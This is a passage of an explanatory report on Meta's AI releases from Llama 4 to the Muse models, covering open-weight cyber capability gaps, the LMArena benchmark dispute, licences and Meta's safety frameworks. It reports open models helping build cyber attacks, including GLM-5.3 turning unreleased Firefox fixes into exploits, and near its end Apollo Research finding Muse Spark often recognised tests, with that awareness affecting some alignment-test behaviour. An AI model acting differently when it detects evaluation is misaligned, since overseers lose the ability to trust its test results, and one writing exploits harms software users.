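The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published one such comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. One simulation had 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In the 32-step simulation, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven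 months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

The closed models cost about $85 for a long run on a simulated network, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards barely hindered the testers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards permitted help with developing cyber attacks, but that the model might resist hijacking better than other Chinese open models. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results don't show that the models could break into a well-protected company.

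Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate from 16 October 2026 that puts the best open model, by then GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Epoch used a different measure from the one used in July, so this does not mean the gap had widened since then. The cybersecurity gap looks larger than the gap in general ability, which Epoch put at an average of four months for the first part of 2026.

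Defenders of open weights find a half-year gap between closed and open models reassuring. They argue that paying customers of a closed model could do whatever an open model can do months earlier, which gave security teams time to find and fix the same weaknesses. Critics object that closed developers can watch for attacks and ban the people behind them, but about six months later anyone can have similar abilities without that monitoring. Six months is also too short for a hospital or local council that takes a year to replace old software.

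Publishing a security fix can put users at risk until they receive it. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Firefox is traditional open-source software whose code many people read, and an attacker could have been one of those readers.

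The size of the gap also affects the marginal-risk argument. A new open model that only matches GLM-5.3 adds little to what people can already download, but one that catches up with the best closed models would add a great deal, because it would give everyone abilities that were previously available only with monitoring. If open source had been "leading the way", as the account announced in July 2024, Meta could no longer have defended a release by pointing to what existing tools could do.

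## From Llama 4 to Muse, 2025 to 2026

On 5 April 2025, Meta used the account to announce Scout and Maverick, the first two Llama 4 models. In Thread Reader App's copy of the thread, Meta describes both as the best in their class at handling text and images together, and says Scout can take in 10 million tokens at once. That is several million words, and nearly 80 times the limit for Llama 3.1. Under the terms, anyone could download the models except people and companies based in the European Union.

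The 10-million-token figure was largely an extrapolation. Meta said in its blog post that it had trained Scout on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, about a fortieth of that length, and relied on the model's ability to generalize to longer ones. Meta's main evidence was that Scout could find a planted passage in a very long text, which is much easier than reasoning about the whole text.

### The leaderboard dispute

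Meta also advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. LMArena turns these votes into ratings like those of chess players. If one model leads another by d points, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Maverick's score put it in second place, behind only a Google model.

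LMArena had given that score to "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version that Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released. Meta's blog post called it an "experimental chat version", and a note under a chart mentioned the tuning. As with the translation figure of 2022, a careful reader could find the qualification, but someone who saw only the headline number would have expected a better model than the one developers were getting.

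LMArena responded on X that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a custom model optimised for human preference. LMArena changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental model often gave long, chatty answers full of emoji. The released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with all kinds of custom variants. Some people made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions. A Meta AI executive denied this on X that April, writing "that's simply not true and we would never do that" (Fortune, 2026). No public evidence contradicts the denial, but it doesn't address the complaint about LMArena. In January 2026, after leaving Meta, LeCun told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit", with different models used for different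 tests. LeCun had not run the Llama 4 team and was by then a critic of Meta's direction, but the LMArena episode fits his account.

### A new division and a more cautious letter

Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis argue in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (2026) that the "disastrous" Llama 4 release drove Zuckerberg to rebuild the AI organisation. The timing supports their argument, as Goldman's *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org* (2025) reported the founding of Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) on 30 June, less than three months after the launch. McKay reports in *Meta Goes All-In on 'Superintelligence'* that Meta had paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Wang's company, Scale AI. In August Meta divided MSL into four teams. According to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*, these included FAIR and TBD Lab, the group under Wang that would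 develop the language models.

The account kept announcing research through the upheaval. On 14 August 2025 it posted a thread about DINOv3, a model that turns images into numerical descriptions for other programs to use. Meta had trained it on 1.7 billion images without human labels. Meta's main claim was that a single DINOv3 model, left unchanged, could beat specialised systems at several tasks, such as marking which parts of a picture belong to which object. Meta released the weights under a licence that allowed commercial use. According to Meta's blog post, the World Resources Institute, an environmental organisation, used DINOv3 to measure tree heights in part of Kenya, reducing the average error from 4.1 metres with the previous DINO model to 1.2 metres.

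Zuckerberg had meanwhile become more guarded about opening Meta's most advanced models. In a letter of 30 July 2025 about "personal superintelligence", AI beyond human ability that would serve each person's goals, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Fortune (2025) noted that he cited new safety concerns. A year earlier he had called open source the path forward. The change was smaller than it looked, because Meta had already told the NTIA that it might not release every model. But the letter did not commit Meta to opening anything in particular.

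LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta to found a company building AI that learns how the physical world works. He had long doubted that language models alone could reach human-level intelligence, which is enough to explain his departure. There is no good evidence that he left over open weights, though he had been Meta's most outspoken defender of releasing them.

### Muse Spark, Muse Glimmer and the undecided 1.3

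Thread Reader App's collection dates from February 2026, before the first Muse model, so Meta's websites are the better record of how the company presented the Muse family. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), published on 8 April, announced that the model was available in Meta's own app and website, with a private API preview for "select partners". Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the closed release a pivot from the earlier strategy. Meta wrote that "we hope to open-source future versions". Zuckerberg was firmer on Threads, saying that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

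Meta made more modest claims for Muse Spark than it had for Llama 4. The technical post, also titled *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), describes the model as competitive in several areas but with gaps in coding and long tasks. Neither post explains why Meta kept the weights private. Safety may have been one reason, but Meta was also starting to serve developers directly, and in July it released an upgrade, Muse Spark 1.1. Zuckerberg's 2024 case for openness had rested partly on Meta not needing to sell access to its models, an argument that weakens as Meta builds a business selling that access.

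Meta released weights again on 10 August 2026, this time for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on data generated by the larger Muse Spark models. The weights would take up about 60 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, but Meta compressed them to a quarter of that size, or four bits each. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), the compressed model needs less than 20 gigabytes and runs on a computer with one consumer graphics card. In Meta's own tests, it beat two open models of similar size, from Google and Alibaba, on half of about two dozen benchmarks.

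Glimmer's licence was a bigger departure from Llama than its size was. Glimmer is released under Apache 2.0, according to the model card that arpecious reproduced in *Optime 30B*, a modified version of the model. This standard open-source licence does not limit how large a user can be or list forbidden purposes, so Glimmer avoids the objections to Llama's licence. However, the Open Source Initiative's definition for AI requires more than a suitable licence.

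Zuckerberg published an essay the same day, *The Future is for Everyone*, arguing that safety depends on a balance of power and that superintelligence should not belong to a few institutions. He promised to "resume releasing some open source models soon" (quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*). The word "some" left room for Meta to keep its best models closed. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that he also asked the government to lower barriers for American open models so that they could compete with China's. Meta planned to release an open version of Muse Spark 1.2 next.

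On 2 September Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, its most capable model at that point, but had not decided whether to publish the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, pointed out that European law gives companies little reason to open a model this advanced. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some of its Article 53 duties, mainly those on documentation, unless they carry "systemic risk".

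The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the parameters used for each token, times the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 this gives

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25

which is well over the line. A model that uses 42 billion parameters per token, as the next open Muse model does, would cross it after about 40 trillion tokens. Meta reported roughly that many for Llama 4 Scout.

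### Two launches in October

Meta introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on 12 October and kept both closed. Three days later it released the weights of Muse Spark Open. Chen's (2026) headline, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, describes the second launch well, though Meta reversed course only for a model it had already surpassed. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, judged in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) that Muse Spark Open was very probably version 1.2 with extra safety training. It therefore trailed version 1.3 and the Wonder models.

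| | Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's claim | "state-of-the-art performance" on tasks for agents | "most capable US open-weight model to date" |
| Access | Only through Meta | Download, or rent from various hosts |
| Right to the weights | None | Free for many developers, with commercial limits |
| Control after release | Meta can monitor use and change or withdraw the models | Meta cannot monitor or recall private copies |

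Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) uses the term "open-weight", which is more accurate than the "open source" of the Llama years because it describes what people received. By limiting the claim to US models, Meta implicitly concedes that Chinese models were better.

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, all of which must be in memory, but the computer only has to read 42 billion of them for each token. Meta advertised the model as able to run on two Apple desktop computers, which have 1,024 gigabytes of memory combined. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 816 gigabytes, so it fits. Each machine reads about 1,200 gigabytes a second, so if the two take turns, they can produce at most about 29 tokens a second (1,200 ÷ 42). If they had to read every parameter for each token, they would produce only one or two a second. Few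 households will buy two such machines, but a small company could, and it could then run the model without an outside host.

Muse Spark Open's licence is much stricter than Glimmer's. According to Lambert, a company that earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta to deploy the model. Llama's limit of 700 million users affected only a few very large companies, while this one affects many medium-sized firms. Products must display "Built with Muse", and users must accept a list of prohibited uses. Internal research and applications are allowed. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines don't treat licences with such commercial restrictions as open source, so the model would probably not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, however much compute its training used.

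The terms also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers may safely train other models on those outputs. This is in tension with Zuckerberg's August essay, where he defended training one model on another's output and wrote that "you can learn from anything you can observe" (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026). Lambert expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

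### What Meta requires before releasing weights

Meta said that Muse Spark Open "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It called the framework the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, apparently the latest name for a policy it had already rewritten once.

Meta published the original, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025. It covered cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. Under the framework, Meta would stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack and Meta could not reduce the risk. If a model gave attackers significant help, Meta would hold it back until it had reduced the risk to a moderate level.

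The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, came out alongside Muse Spark in April 2026. Meta added loss of control as a risk, meaning that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. It also lowered the threshold for high risk, which now covers any model whose release could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. But Meta dropped its plain commitment to stop development when the risk is critical. Development may now proceed if Meta judges the risks to be "within acceptable levels".

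Meta first tests the model before adding any safeguards and assigns it a risk level. If the risk is high or critical, Meta adds protections and checks that the remaining risk is moderate or lower. The chief AI officer, Wang, or the director of alignment and risk then decides whether to release the model. Wang also runs the division that builds the models, which is a conflict of interest. In August Zuckerberg promised that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria and review whether releases met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). That would help if the review happens before Meta releases the weights.

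The April framework covers catastrophes that people could not bring about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". On a strict reading, this means Meta can't excuse a dangerous release by pointing to a Chinese model that is already available. The rule addresses a weakness in the marginal-risk argument, which is that each open model makes the next look harmless by comparison.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says that the same standards apply to open and closed models, but they are harder to meet with open weights. Meta had found the original Muse Spark safe "given its deployment context", which included filters around the model and monitoring of live traffic. A downloaded model doesn't come with either, so Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training and advised developers to add their own guardrails.

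Users can undo this training. If the model was already at moderate risk before it, removing the safeguards would be tolerable under Meta's own rules, but if the training lowered the risk to moderate, the release depended on a protection that a capable attacker can remove. Meta did not say in the launch post which was the case, and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Under the April rules, Meta should publish a report in a timely manner around the release. With open weights, a delayed report can come too late to matter, because Meta cannot withdraw the weights as it could a closed model.

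It was also unclear how far the tests could be trusted. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had examined a nearly finished version of the original Muse Spark and found that it recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had seen. Meta's follow-up found early signs that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in a small number of alignment tests, none of them about dangerous capabilities. Meta decided this was no reason to delay the launch. Outsiders can at least investigate the problem in the later model, because its weights are open.

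### How the October claims held up

Meta's claim for Muse Spark Open, which it qualified with "to date", was true when Meta made it. Lambert called the model the strongest American open model "by quite some margin", though behind China's GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which had both been out for about two months or more. He thought Muse Spark Open and the first model from the American company Reflection had together roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. He also mentioned rumours that more strong American open models were coming.

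The claim for Muse Wonder was weaker from the start. Lambert rated the Wonder models as very strong on traditional benchmarks but behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and about level with the best from OpenAI and Google. His ranking casts doubt on Meta's claim but doesn't disprove it, because the claim was about tasks for agents, which traditional benchmarks measure poorly.

### The new profile text

Meta changed the account's profile description during the same autumn. Digg's copy of the profile from 2 September 2026 uses the phrase "open science", which Meta had used for the first LLaMA. Its copy from 5 November has "personal superintelligence", Zuckerberg's phrase from July 2025. The change could have come at any point in those nine weeks, before or after the October launches. Meta released the largest open model in its history in the same period, so the new description should not be read as a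 retreat from open weights.
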